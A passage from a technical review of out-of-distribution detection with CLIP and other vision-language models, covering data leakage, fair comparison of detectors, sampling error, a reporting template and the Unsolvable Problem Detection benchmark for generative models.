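Comparisons between CLIP models suggest the same. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that, without fine-tuning, accuracy on the known classes accounts for at least 92% of the variation in OOD detection among CLIP models. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also finds a close relationship, but reports that, at equal accuracy, models trained on WIT, OpenAI's private collection, detect OOD images better than models trained on LAION. The pretraining data therefore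 affect OOD detection beyond their effect on accuracy. Exposure to the unknown classes is one possible reason, but the two collections may differ in many other ways.

Recognising the known classes is not always enough to detect unknown ones, as *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows. The study tested CLIP and six models trained on medical material. For photographs of the retina, the known classes were healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy. The unknown images showed two other eye diseases, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, or were ordinary ImageNet photographs. All figures are AUROCs with MCM, and the first column measures how well the model recognises the two known classes.

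| Model | Known classes | Other eye diseases | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.00% | 50.00% | 99.83% |
| UniMed-CLIP (general medical) | 79.55% | 69.15% | 82.80% |
| FLAIR (eye specialist) | 94.28% | 53.93% | 76.35% |

CLIP could not distinguish healthy eyes from diseased ones, and it did no better with the other diseases. It still separated images of retinas from ImageNet photographs almost perfectly, even though ordinary photographs are the images most familiar to it. In this case, familiarity with the unknown images did not visibly hurt detection.

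FLAIR recognised the known classes well but was barely better than chance at detecting the other diseases as OOD. This may be because MCM had only two names to compare, "healthy" and "diabetic retinopathy", and an eye with glaucoma may fit one of them clearly better than the other. Ju and colleagues raised FLAIR's result to 72.6% by fine-tuning it with LoCoOp on 50 images per class, and to 74.1% by also adding descriptions of the signs of each disease. They also tested changes of camera and image quality, but counted the altered images of known classes as OOD. OpenOOD v1.5 counts such images as ID, so their "full-spectrum" results are not comparable with its results.

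Replacing everyday objects with pathology slides, as Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest, thus makes both the known and unknown classes less familiar to the model. A low AUROC on such a test is hard to interpret without the accuracy on the known classes and, preferably, the results of a linear probe on the same encoder.

### A test for leaks in the fitted data

Researchers can establish a leak into the data used to fit a detector much more easily than pretraining exposure, because they control those data. Vishnu Balachandran's *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports such a leak in a benchmark of scanned documents. The benchmark counted memos as unknown, but the network had learned to classify them and the detector's set of known documents included them. The detector rated memos as familiar, which was correct given the network and data it used, and had the AUROC of 32.6% mentioned earlier.

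Balachandran turned the symptoms into a test that does not require retraining the network. An evaluator computes two AUROCs from its embeddings:

1. The first comes from a linear classifier that has labelled examples of both the known and the supposedly unknown images. This shows whether the two groups can be separated at all.
2. The second is the better result of two ordinary detectors, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, which use only the known images.

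The split is suspicious if the first figure is at least 95% and the second is below 65%. A class that the network learned to recognise is easy to separate with labels, but a detector fitted on that class has no basis for rejecting it.

Balachandran tested the method on ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, each fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. It detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases. Removing the suspect class from the detector's known images and refitting the detector gave clearer evidence. The better detector's AUROC was 25–78% with the leak and 81–100% without it.

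The audit of existing benchmarks paired each of these four networks with six other datasets. Only one of the 24 pairs raised an alarm, the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unknown set. Its two figures, 95.3% and 63.5%, were both very near the thresholds. Balachandran treats it as a false alarm because the two datasets are hard to tell apart. The audit's result is reassuring but not surprising, since researchers who take their unknown images from another dataset do not normally fit the detector on that dataset.

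This test finds leaks into the fitted data, but a benchmark can pass it even when most of its "unknown" images are ID. Two of the 24 pairs had CIFAR-10 as the known set and STL-10 as the unknown one. These datasets share nine of their ten classes, so nearly all the "unknown" images are ID under the label-set definition. Both pairs still passed because the better detector reached 77% with one network and 80% with the other, perhaps by picking up differences in how the pictures look.

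The fitted data can also leak in the opposite direction, when they include the unknown classes as examples to reject. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) studied a milder version of this with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a set of sample outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and 300,000 random images as outliers, outlier exposure came close to a perfect score on the usual tests. It did better the more the sample outliers resembled the test images, and the near-perfect results depended on that resemblance. On larger benchmarks of new classes, with outliers from a subset of YFCC100M, its average AUROC was only 71.12%, against 84.05% for ordinary training.

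Balachandran's test only partly applies to vision-language models. The audit included no CLIP models among its four networks and no ImageNet-scale benchmarks. A few-shot method such as LoCoOp has a set of known images, so an evaluator could remove a suspect class and refit the method. MCM has only a list of class names, so an evaluator can check whether an unknown class is on it by reading the list. Detectors that adapt during testing take in unknown images by design.

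The test is unsuitable for checking pretraining exposure. Nobody can quickly retrain CLIP with one class removed from its pretraining data, and poor detection has other causes. For example, zero-shot CLIP fell below the 65% threshold on textures even though it used no fitted data that could have leaked.

### What an evaluator can check

If the pretraining data are public, as they are for models trained on LAION, the easiest check is to search the captions for the names of the unknown classes and their synonyms. Many matches for a class show that the pretraining data included it. Finding no matches is weaker evidence that the class was absent, because a photo of a Great Pyrenees may have only the caption "our dog at the lake".

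The next step is to look for near-copies of the test images and report results with and without them. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) does this for robustness tests, using a small part of CLIP's training data. It criticises Radford and colleagues for assuming that the overlapping images are otherwise like the rest of the test set. If the copies are easier pictures, a higher score on them does not prove that the model remembered them.

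Near-copies are an extreme case of similarity, which one can also measure on a continuous scale. Wang, Vaze and Han did so for sample outliers, and the same formula would work for pretraining data. For $n$ test images with embeddings $z_i$, it averages the distance $d$ to the $K$ nearest images in the other collection, $z_{i1},\dots,z_{iK}$:

$$D=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(z_i,z_{ik})$$

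If a detector does much better on test images with close neighbours than on those without, exposure may be helping it. But the images without close neighbours may be harder for other reasons, so this is only a correlation.

The most convincing check is to remove the relevant material from the training data and retrain the model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) does this for changes of style. It compares a CLIP model trained only on natural images from LAION with one trained on a mixed sample of the same size. The two were about equally accurate on cleaned test sets of natural images, but on most sets of drawings and other renderings the first model had only about 40% of the second's accuracy. A similar experiment for OOD detection could remove every picture and mention of certain dog breeds, then test whether MCM gets better or worse at rejecting them. This would be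 expensive but could isolate the effect of having seen those breeds in training.

When the pretraining data is unavailable, as with OpenAI's CLIP, the evidence has to come from comparing models, and these comparisons can be ambiguous. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used three sizes of DINOv3, a model pretrained without labels, to measure how far each image lay from the known ones. With 200 ImageNet classes as known, the AUROC on NINCO rose from 70.0% for the smallest model to 90.8% for the largest. They plausibly attribute the gain to better representations, but a larger model may also retain more of what it saw. Only a check for overlap with the pretraining data could show whether that contributed.

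Another option is to test on photographs taken after the model's release, which cannot have been in its pretraining data. The model may still have seen the class, however, since a new photograph of a sheep shows the same kind of animal as older ones. Ruling out exposure to the class requires objects that are themselves newer than the model, and even these can closely resemble older ones, as new phones resemble last year's.

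## Comparing detectors fairly

With the base version of CLIP, Jiang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 25.40% for NegLabel, the detector that adds dictionary words as negative labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues report 80.2% with the same version. The test images probably account for most of the difference. Jiang and colleagues used plants, scenes and textures, while Rozumnyi and colleagues used pictures that people had once mistaken for known classes. The NegLabel settings also differed. Jiang and colleagues put each label into the phrase "The nice" and split 10,000 negative labels into 100 groups. Rozumnyi and colleagues averaged eight phrasings of each label, used 5,000 negative labels and give the formula without groups. The score called MCM also varies between papers. Rozumnyi and colleagues use a temperature of 0.01, while Ming and colleagues set it to 1.

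Readers can attribute a difference between two published numbers to the detectors only if everything else matches: the pretrained model, its pretraining data, the prompt wording, the information supplied, the test images, the accuracy on the known classes and the data used for tuning. Hardly any two papers match on all seven, so it helps to know roughly by how many points each can shift a result.

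### One set of images for every model

Fi-ImageNet-1k, from September 2026, tests trained classifiers and zero-shot models on the same unknown images. The unknown images come from ImageNet's own validation set, where they were mislabeled as known classes, so they went through the same collection process as the known images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues started from the 2,597 images that ReImageNet's annotators had not assigned to any class. For each image, their own annotators saw the original label, a description written by the language model GPT-5.4 and the results of a reverse image search. They also saw the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and those that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label. Two annotators judged each image independently, and the researchers accepted their verdicts when they matched. When they differed, a third annotator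 joined the pair to review the image.

The annotators had to name what an image showed before accepting it as unknown. This left 655 images with 522 different labels. In 358 of the images, the object is closely related to the class it had been mistaken for, such as a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. The other 297 include odder mistakes, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

The known side has 48,365 validation images, because the researchers also left out the 980 ambiguous ones. Leaving them out probably makes the test a little easier, because images that are hard to identify tend to get low scores, and keeping them would lower the threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

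### Trained classifiers against zero-shot models

Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight classifiers trained on ImageNet with 21 detectors. The lowest FPR95, 64.4%, came from using the relative Mahalanobis++ detector with a linear probe on DINOv3-7B, a very large model pretrained without labels. Relative Mahalanobis++ rescales embeddings to length one and compares an image's distance from the nearest known class with its distance from the known images as a whole. The lowest FPR95 for ResNet-50 was 80.2%.

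They also tested eight CLIP-type zero-shot models. Without negative labels, SigLIP-SO400M and SigLIP2-g had the best FPR95, at 71.8%. To get better negative labels, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for 20 categories easily confused with each known class, such as "Dutch shepherd" for "German shepherd". They removed any that were known classes and kept about 19,600. These labels lowered SigLIP2-g's FPR95 to 51.3%, and adding 5,000 WordNet words lowered it to 51.2%.

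The table gives each zero-shot model's FPR95 and its accuracy on the known classes under ReImageNet's corrected labels. The column without negative labels shows the best of seven detectors, and the other FPR95 columns use the NegLabel formula.

| Model | Accuracy | No negative labels | WordNet | GPT-5.4 labels | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 80.2% | 73.4% | 33.6% |
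| CLIP-L/14 | 81.3% | 84.0% | 75.3% | 63.3% | 21.5% |
| AIMv2-L | 83.2% | 82.9% | 75.1% | 60.6% | 15.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-H/14 | 86.6% | 76.3% | 77.3% | 55.1% | 9.2% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 87.8% | 71.8% | 74.0% | 55.6% | 7.8% |
| PE-Core-L/14 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 74.8% | 55.5% | 8.2% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 88.5% | 72.5% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 88.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Mean | 84.7% | 77.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 13.8% |

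How much better trained classifiers look than zero-shot models depends on which models are compared. A Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, about the same size as CLIP-B/16's image network, had an FPR95 of 69.0%, while CLIP-B/16 without negative labels had 87.0%. But the trained network was also more accurate, classifying 89.3% of the known images correctly, compared with 73.5% for CLIP-B/16. Models with similar accuracy are much closer in FPR95. DINOv2-g with a linear probe had an accuracy of 89.1% and an FPR95 of 68.7%, while SigLIP2-g had 88.6% and 71.8%.

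The two kinds of model also receive different information. The trained classifiers learned from over a million labelled photographs of the known classes. The zero-shot models had only the class names, until GPT-5.4 supplied names of things likely to be confused with those classes. The drop from 64.4% to 51.3% therefore compares labelled photographs with a language model's knowledge of which things resemble each other, and is not evidence that zero-shot models have better image embeddings.

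The choice of test images can reverse the result. Here are average FPR95 values over the eight trained classifiers and the eight zero-shot models:

| Test images | Trained, best detector | WordNet | GPT-5.4 labels | Both vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 5.0% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% |
| Textures | 24.9% | 66.4% | 72.4% | 67.9% |
| NINCO | 27.9% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 36.6% | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
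| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 69.7% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

On plants, NegLabel with WordNet beats the trained classifiers. On textures, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, the trained classifiers are well ahead of NegLabel with every vocabulary tested. The trained classifiers have some advantage in this table because the researchers picked the best of 21 detectors for each model and test set, but that is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap on textures.

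Jiang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about zero-shot detection from the popular ImageNet benchmark. They fine-tuned CLIP-B/16 on ImageNet and applied eight conventional methods to it. The best of these, NPOS, had an FPR95 of 37.93%, while NegLabel had 25.40% without any training. The comparison is good in one respect, because every method started from the same pretrained model. But the result may not hold for unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones.

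### Supplying the true names

The "True names" column comes from a deliberately unrealistic experiment in which Rozumnyi and colleagues used the 522 correct labels as the negative labels. The average FPR95 over the eight models fell to 13.8%, compared with 58.6% for the best practical vocabulary, and five models had an FPR95 below 10%.

As in Fort and colleagues' experiment with the CIFAR-10 names, the larger models' embeddings hold most of the necessary information, and the detector mainly lacks the right words. CLIP-B/16 is a partial exception because it still accepted 33.6% of the unknown images when given all their names. Its embeddings are therefore part of the problem, as they were with Cao and colleagues' bird species.

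Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is whether the list includes the right names, or vocabulary coverage. This is probably most of the explanation, but the lists they compare also differ in how many irrelevant labels they contain. The list of true names is short, and every label on it describes something in the test. The generated list has about 19,600 labels, most of which match none of the unknown images but may accidentally match known ones.

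Some of their other results suggest that such surplus labels do harm. FPR95 rose to 60.9% when they merged ten sets of GPT-5.4 suggestions, an average of 73.6 labels per known class. It rose from 58.8% to 62.8% when they combined one set of suggestions with 20,000 WordNet words instead of 5,000. Adding the 522 true names to the 19,600 generated ones would separate the effect of surplus labels from that of coverage. If FPR95 then fell almost to 13.8%, coverage alone would explain the difference.

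The rule for accepting images also favours the true names. Images of unknown objects that the annotators could not identify were classed as ambiguous, so every image left in the test shows something with a known name.

### How far the results extend

Fi-ImageNet-1k is a poor guide to how often a detector would fail in use, because its images are harder to reject than most of what a wildlife camera, for example, would photograph. Someone accepted each of these images as a picture of a known class when ImageNet was built, so the set consists of the unknown images most likely to fool people, whose judgments of resemblance partly match the models' outputs. With EVA02-L, the most accurate trained classifier, the best FPR95 was 65.0% on these images but 16.9% on NINCO.

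The set is also the hardest by FPR95, but not by AUROC. EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 84.2% on it and 83.3% on IN1k-OOD, an older collection of 50,000 images. However, IN1k-OOD contains many known objects, and on a cleaned sample the AUROC was 91.3%.

GPT-5.4 both described the images to the annotators and wrote the negative labels, which may have given its vocabulary an advantage. The annotators probably found it easier to accept an image as unknown when GPT-5.4 could name it, and they may sometimes have adopted its wording. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to list categories just outside each known class, which is where this test set lies. On iNaturalist's plants, the same vocabulary did far worse than WordNet's.

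The 64.4% figure is the lowest among 168 combinations of classifier and detector, and the researchers chose it using the test results. The lowest of many numbers can look better than it should through luck. Choosing a detector separately for each classifier appears to make little difference here. Relative Mahalanobis++ alone averages 70.3% over the eight classifiers, against 69.7% when the best detector is chosen for each one.

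Using the same detector for every classifier can still favour some classifiers over others. DINOv3-7B ranks first of the eight with relative Mahalanobis++ but seventh with MSP, where its FPR95 is 80.2%. Someone who tested only with MSP would conclude that DINOv3 is one of the weaker models for this task.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also used the test images to choose several vocabulary settings. They used 5,000 WordNet words because this beat the usual 10,000 for seven of the eight models, and 20 suggestions per class because results stopped improving at about that number. For EOE, the method that asks a language model for outlier names, they used the best of three prompts. These choices make the practical vocabularies look slightly better than they would on new images, so the gap between them and the true names could be larger than 45 points.

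### The same method on different models

On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the FPR95 of NegLabel with WordNet ranged from 68.9% to 80.2% across the eight zero-shot models, a difference of 11 points from changing only the model. Jiang and colleagues found a wider range on the popular benchmark with identical settings, from 23.63% with AltCLIP to 39.66% with ALIGN, another model trained on captioned images. Among five versions of OpenAI's CLIP, FPR95 ranged from 24.81% to 30.70%. By comparison, NegLabel beat CLIPN by 5.7 points in the same paper. A new method could easily appear to beat an equally good older one if it was tested on a better model.

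The choice of model can also change which method performs better. Compared with the best detector that uses no negative labels, negative labels from WordNet lowered FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k by 6.8 points with CLIP-B/16 but raised it by 2.2 points with SigLIP-SO400M. Methods therefore need to be compared on the same model, and a general claim requires repeating the comparison on more than one model.

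ALIGN is another example. It came last of the eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same four sets of unknown images, and ALIGN had the lowest average FPR95, 29.31%, though it ranked only third by AUROC. That study used a different score, which compares the best-matching class name with all the class names and a set of general prompts such as "an unrelated object". ALIGN's FPR95 also varied widely between image sets. It was 4.58% on iNaturalist and 60.74% on Textures.

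Pretraining data matter even when the network design stays the same. Lee and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP-B/16 with an OpenCLIP model of the same design trained on LAION-2B. The LAION model was better on iNaturalist, with an FPR95 of 18.30% against 23.80%, but worse on the other three sets. On average it was 3.4 points worse. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven matched pairs of trained classifiers, with one in each pair pretrained on ImageNet-21k and the other trained only on ImageNet-1k. The pretrained classifier was better in every pair, by 4.7 points on average. Some of this gain may come from exposure, because ImageNet-21k has labelled photographs of many classes that resemble the known ones.

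For the same reason, Lee and colleagues' broader claim that vision-language models beat image-only detectors calls for caution. CLIP-B/16 had an average FPR95 of 32.87%, against 52.60% for their best image-only detector, and they attribute the advantage to CLIP's use of language. But CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, while their image-only networks were trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Because the models differ in both the amount of training data and the use of language, the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

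### The wording of the prompts

Lee and colleagues also tested how much prompt wording matters. They rewrote the prompts for the known classes with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures, and left the prompts for unknown content unchanged. For each rewritten set, they measured how far its text embeddings had shifted from the originals and how much CLIP-B/16's AUROC had changed. Larger shifts tended to accompany lower AUROC (correlation about −0.42).

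A correlation of −0.42 means that the distance moved accounts for only about 18% of the variation in AUROC, so distance is a weak predictor of whether a particular rewording will do harm. The correlation also does not give the size of a typical loss. The researchers describe the detector as robust to noisy images but fragile to changes in text, but the two are hard to compare because there is no common scale for blur and changes of wording.

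They found a clearer effect when a prompt for unknown content also covered the known classes. With cat and dog breeds as the known classes, adding "a photo of a pet" to the prompts for unknown content made detection much worse, because that prompt also matches images the detector should accept. The same happened with food, birds and dog breeds.

*Jolia* (2026) reports an even larger effect of wording on a related task, detecting abnormalities in CT scans from text descriptions. Across eight prompt templates, the best and worst differed by up to 24 points of AUROC for some models. The paper argues that picking the best template for each model is unfair because it rewards a model for phrases that were common in its training reports, so it combines the templates instead.

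When a language model writes the outlier names, its prompt also affects the results. EOE comes with three prompts, for far, near and fine-grained outliers. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured average FPR95 values of 78.4%, 83.4% and 70.2%, respectively. On Places, however, the fine-grained prompt was the worst of the three, 12.5 points worse than the near-outlier prompt.

### Training and accuracy on the known classes

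Detectors for conventional classifiers also depend on the model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 detectors on VGG-13 (an older convolutional network trained from scratch) and a fine-tuned Vision Transformer. They used four sets of known classes and three training methods, with five random seeds for each combination of network and training method. They grouped the unknown datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the known images in CLIP's embedding space.

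Instead of naming one winner, they ranked the detectors in each setting and used statistical tests to find the group that could not be told apart from the best. These were the usual members of the leading groups:

| Task | VGG-13 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified known images | Scores based on class probabilities | Scores based on class probabilities |
| Near unknowns | Energy and maximum logit | No single type |
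| Middle and far unknowns | Scores based on distances and directions among embeddings | Mostly scores based on how badly a simplified description of the known images fits |

A detector that wins on VGG-13 is therefore not a safe choice for a Vision Transformer. The researchers also tried to predict good detectors for a new network from the arrangement of its training images in embedding space, without using any unknown images. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, its shortlist reduced the performance gap to the best possible detector by 55% to 80%. But on 47 ImageNet models, its shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same size. The method cannot yet replace testing on larger models, and the study did not include zero-shot use of CLIP.

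Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared unknown images only with known images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Most of the results in Fi-ImageNet-1k and the popular benchmarks also include misclassified known images. This matters when two models differ in accuracy, because the less accurate model has more known images with low confidence. It therefore needs a lower threshold to accept 95% of the known images, which lets in more unknown images.

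Reporting accuracy helps in comparing detectors, but models with similar accuracy can still differ in detection. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested CLIP image networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, with and without an intermediate training stage on a larger set of 12,000 ImageNet classes. The extra stage changed accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.6 points but lowered FPR95 by about 3.4 points.

### Choosing settings without the test images

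A detector with an adjustable setting needs some data to choose it. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show how to do this without real unknown images. Their score, LogitGap, sorts the logits $z'_1\ge z'_2\ge\dots$ and measures how far the highest one is above the average of the next few:

$$S(x)=z'_1-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}z'_j$$

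If $N$ covers all the classes, this is nearly the quantity that MCM measures at a temperature of 1. The new element is using only the top $N$ classes, which leaves out those unrelated to the image. To choose $N$, the researchers took at most 100 known images and made artificial outliers by blending their embeddings and adding noise. They then picked the $N$ that best separated the known images from the outliers.

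With CLIP-B/16 and ImageNet as the known classes, the tuned version had an average FPR95 of 74.92% on NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. Setting $N$ to 20% of the number of classes gave 75.18%, and MCM had 78.83%, so little of the improvement over MCM came from tuning.

The same comparison is a reason to recalculate published averages. The paper's table gives GL-MCM an average AUROC of 74.74%, 4.7 points behind LogitGap. But its results on the three test sets, 76.03%, 79.50% and 77.31%, average 77.61%, so the true difference is 1.8 points. The two have almost equal average FPR95, and GL-MCM is three points better on NINCO by that metric.

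### How much could be chance?

FPR95 is a proportion, so it has a sampling error like that of an opinion poll. Suppose the threshold is fixed and the $n$ unknown images are independent draws from a much larger collection. If the true false positive rate is $p$, the measured one will be within the following distance of it about 95% of the time:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

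This half-width is at most about 3.9 percentage points for the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, about 1.3 points for the 5,879 images of NINCO, and less than half a point for the 49,000 images of SSB-hard.

The small size of Fi-ImageNet-1k cannot explain why it looks so much harder than NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other test sets. The averages over the subsets were within 0.13 points of the full results, and the typical standard deviation was between 1.39 and 1.80 points, depending on the classifier. The ranking of the 21 detectors also stayed much the same, though the very top places sometimes changed.

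DINOv3-7B's lead over EVA02-L in FPR95, 64.4% to 65.0%, is a difference of four images. When two detectors are tested on the same images, only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in their scores. If they disagree on $m$ of $n$ images and are equally good, the difference in FPR95 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{m}/n$. With 100 disagreements among 655 images, that is 1.5 points, so a lead of less than about three points could easily be luck. Papers could easily report the number of disagreements.

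The formula leaves out several other kinds of uncertainty, and these can be larger:

- **The choice of classes.** NINCO has 64 classes, and with one detector Bitterwolf and colleagues found FPR95 values from 0% to 98% among them. If the classes vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, a new choice of 64 would change the average with a half-width of about six points, not 1.3.
- **The training images.** *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports repeated runs of a few-shot method called Local-Prompt. With one image per class, its average FPR95 was 34.05%, with a standard deviation of 2.75 points. With 16 images per class, it was 24.88%, with a standard deviation of 0.24.
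- **The language model's answers.** Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for EOE's outlier names 30 times. The average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k varied with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, more than EOE's 4.4-point lead over WordNet. Their own vocabulary, with separate suggestions for each class, varied by only 1.0 to 1.5 points.
- **Choices made after seeing the results.** The formula assumes that the researchers had settled on the detector, the prompts and the number of negative labels beforehand.

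An error bar is useful only with a description of what varied. For example, a deterministic detector would have a standard deviation of zero over three runs, however few images the test had.

### A reporting template

The following template covers the conditions that a reader needs to compare two results. The example is Lee and colleagues' result for CLIP-B/16.

| Entry | What the paper reports |
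|---|---|
| Result | Average FPR95 of 32.87% and AUROC of 92.62%, with separate results for each of four test sets |
| Pretrained model | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, without fine-tuning |
| Pretraining data | OpenAI's WebImageText |
| Check for test images in the pretraining data | **Not given** |
| Known classes and images | ImageNet-1k, 50,000 validation images |
| Accuracy on the known classes | **Not given** |
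| Unknown images | About 10,000 each from iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and 5,600 from Textures |
| Check for known objects in the unknown images | **Not given** |
| Information supplied | The class names and an equal number of prompts for unknown content |
| Prompt wording | A few examples and references to earlier papers; full list **not given** |
| Score and settings | Share of the best-matching class name among all the prompts, with a temperature of 1 |
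| Data used to choose settings | The temperature experiment uses the same four sets of unknown images as the final test |
| Variation between runs | Average of three experiments; spread **not given** |
| Sampling error | **Not given**; about 0.5 points either way by the formula above |

The completed entries allow a limited comparison with NegLabel's 25.40%. Both results use CLIP-B/16, ImageNet-1k and the same four sources of unknown images, and the 7.5-point difference is far larger than the sampling error, so the two set-ups probably perform differently on these test sets. But they also differ in the number and content of the extra prompts, the temperature and how they combine the known classes. Which of these changes made NegLabel better cannot be determined from these two results.

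## Testing models that answer in words

A detector built on CLIP gives each image a score, which the user compares with a threshold. Generative vision-language models such as GPT-4V and LLaVA take an image and some text, usually a question, and write an answer. The user might not supply a list of classes, and the output is a sentence, so there is no score for calculating AUROC or FPR95. But a generative model can write that none of the options fits or that the question makes no sense, which CLIP cannot do.

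### From a threshold to a refusal

AUROC and FPR95 cannot be calculated from a generative model's refusals alone, because refusing is a yes-or-no decision, which yields only one pair of acceptance rates. Suppose a model receives a list of class names, 100 images of listed classes and 100 images of unlisted ones, and may answer "none of these". If it gives that answer for 8 of the known images and 70 of the unknown ones, it accepts 92% of the known images and 30% of the unknown ones. A detector that scores each image has a pair of rates like this for every possible threshold. AUROC summarises all the pairs, and FPR95 is the share of unknown images accepted at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of known ones.

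A generative model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. If the answer options are lettered and E stands for "none of the above", one minus the probability of "E" can serve as an ID score, and the user can set a threshold on it as before. This only works if the developer gives access to the probabilities.

For answers without lettered options, Miyai and colleagues suggest in their survey that the perplexity of the response could indicate an unsolvable query. If the response consists of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, its perplexity is

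$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

and a high value means that the model found its own wording unlikely. The trouble is that perplexity depends on phrasing as well as content. Treat each word as one token, and suppose a model answers "dalmatian" with probability 0.4. The perplexity is 2.5. If it writes "a dalmatian" instead, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the perplexity is about 1.7, although the answer is the same. A confident wrong answer also gets a low perplexity, much as an unknown image can get a high softmax probability from an ordinary classifier.

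### Unsolvable Problem Detection

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a successor to OOD detection for generative models. The task tests whether a model declines to answer a multiple-choice question about an image when none of the options is right. There are three types of unsolvable question. The invented examples here all use a photograph of three cows in a field.

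| Type | Name in the paper | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer missing | Absent Answer Detection | How many cows are there? | Two, four, eight |
| All options irrelevant | Incompatible Answer Set Detection | How many cows are there? | Happiness, an oil painting, behind the lamp |
| Image and question mismatched | Incompatible Visual Question Detection | What is the man in the red jacket holding? | An umbrella, a phone, a guitar |

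The benchmark, MM-UPD, reuses questions from MMBench, a popular multiple-choice test of generative vision-language models. The version used had 1,164 questions. Some of them can be answered without the image, so the researchers gave them all to GPT-4 as text only and removed the 124 it answered correctly. They then found a few more by hand, and in total removed 13% of the questions for this reason.

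The researchers made questions with a missing answer by deleting the correct option. They dropped questions that originally had only two options, and those where a remaining option was nearly right, such as "colleagues" when the deleted answer was "friends". This left 820 questions. To make questions with irrelevant options, they shuffled the option sets among the questions and removed cases where the new options happened to fit, which left 919.

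The mismatched questions were harder to make, because shuffling the images leaves many questions that still have a correct answer. If the picture shows a kitchen, for example, the answer to "How many cows are there?" is zero. After removing such questions, the researchers had 356 left.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Each unsolvable question has a solvable partner, for example the same question with the correct option restored. This gives three measures:

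- **Standard accuracy** is the share of solvable questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Unsolvable accuracy** (UPD accuracy in the paper) is the share of unsolvable questions that it correctly declines to answer.
- **Dual accuracy** is the share of pairs in which it gets both questions right.

Dual accuracy is the main measure because a model can score perfectly on either of the others with a useless strategy. A model that always refuses has an unsolvable accuracy of 100%, and one that never refuses may have an excellent standard accuracy, but both have a dual accuracy of zero.

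The other two figures do not determine dual accuracy. Take ten pairs, and suppose that a model gets eight of the solvable questions right (80%) and six of the unsolvable ones (60%). At best, the six successes all belong to pairs whose solvable question it also got right, and dual accuracy is 60%. At worst, two of the six fall in the pairs whose solvable question it got wrong, which leaves four complete pairs, or 40%. In general, with standard accuracy $a$ and unsolvable accuracy $b$, dual accuracy $d$ satisfies

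$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

GPT-4o had a standard accuracy of 80.2% and an unsolvable accuracy of 52.3% on the questions with a missing answer. Its dual accuracy, the share of questions where it both answered the original correctly and recognised the broken version, was 45.6%. A paper that reports only the two separate accuracies leaves out this share, which could have been anywhere from 32.5% to 52.3%.

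The test asks each question several times with the options in a different order, and a model gets credit only if it succeeds every time. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pass a question asked in four orders only 41% of the time. Scores on this test are therefore not comparable with accuracies from a test that asks each question once.

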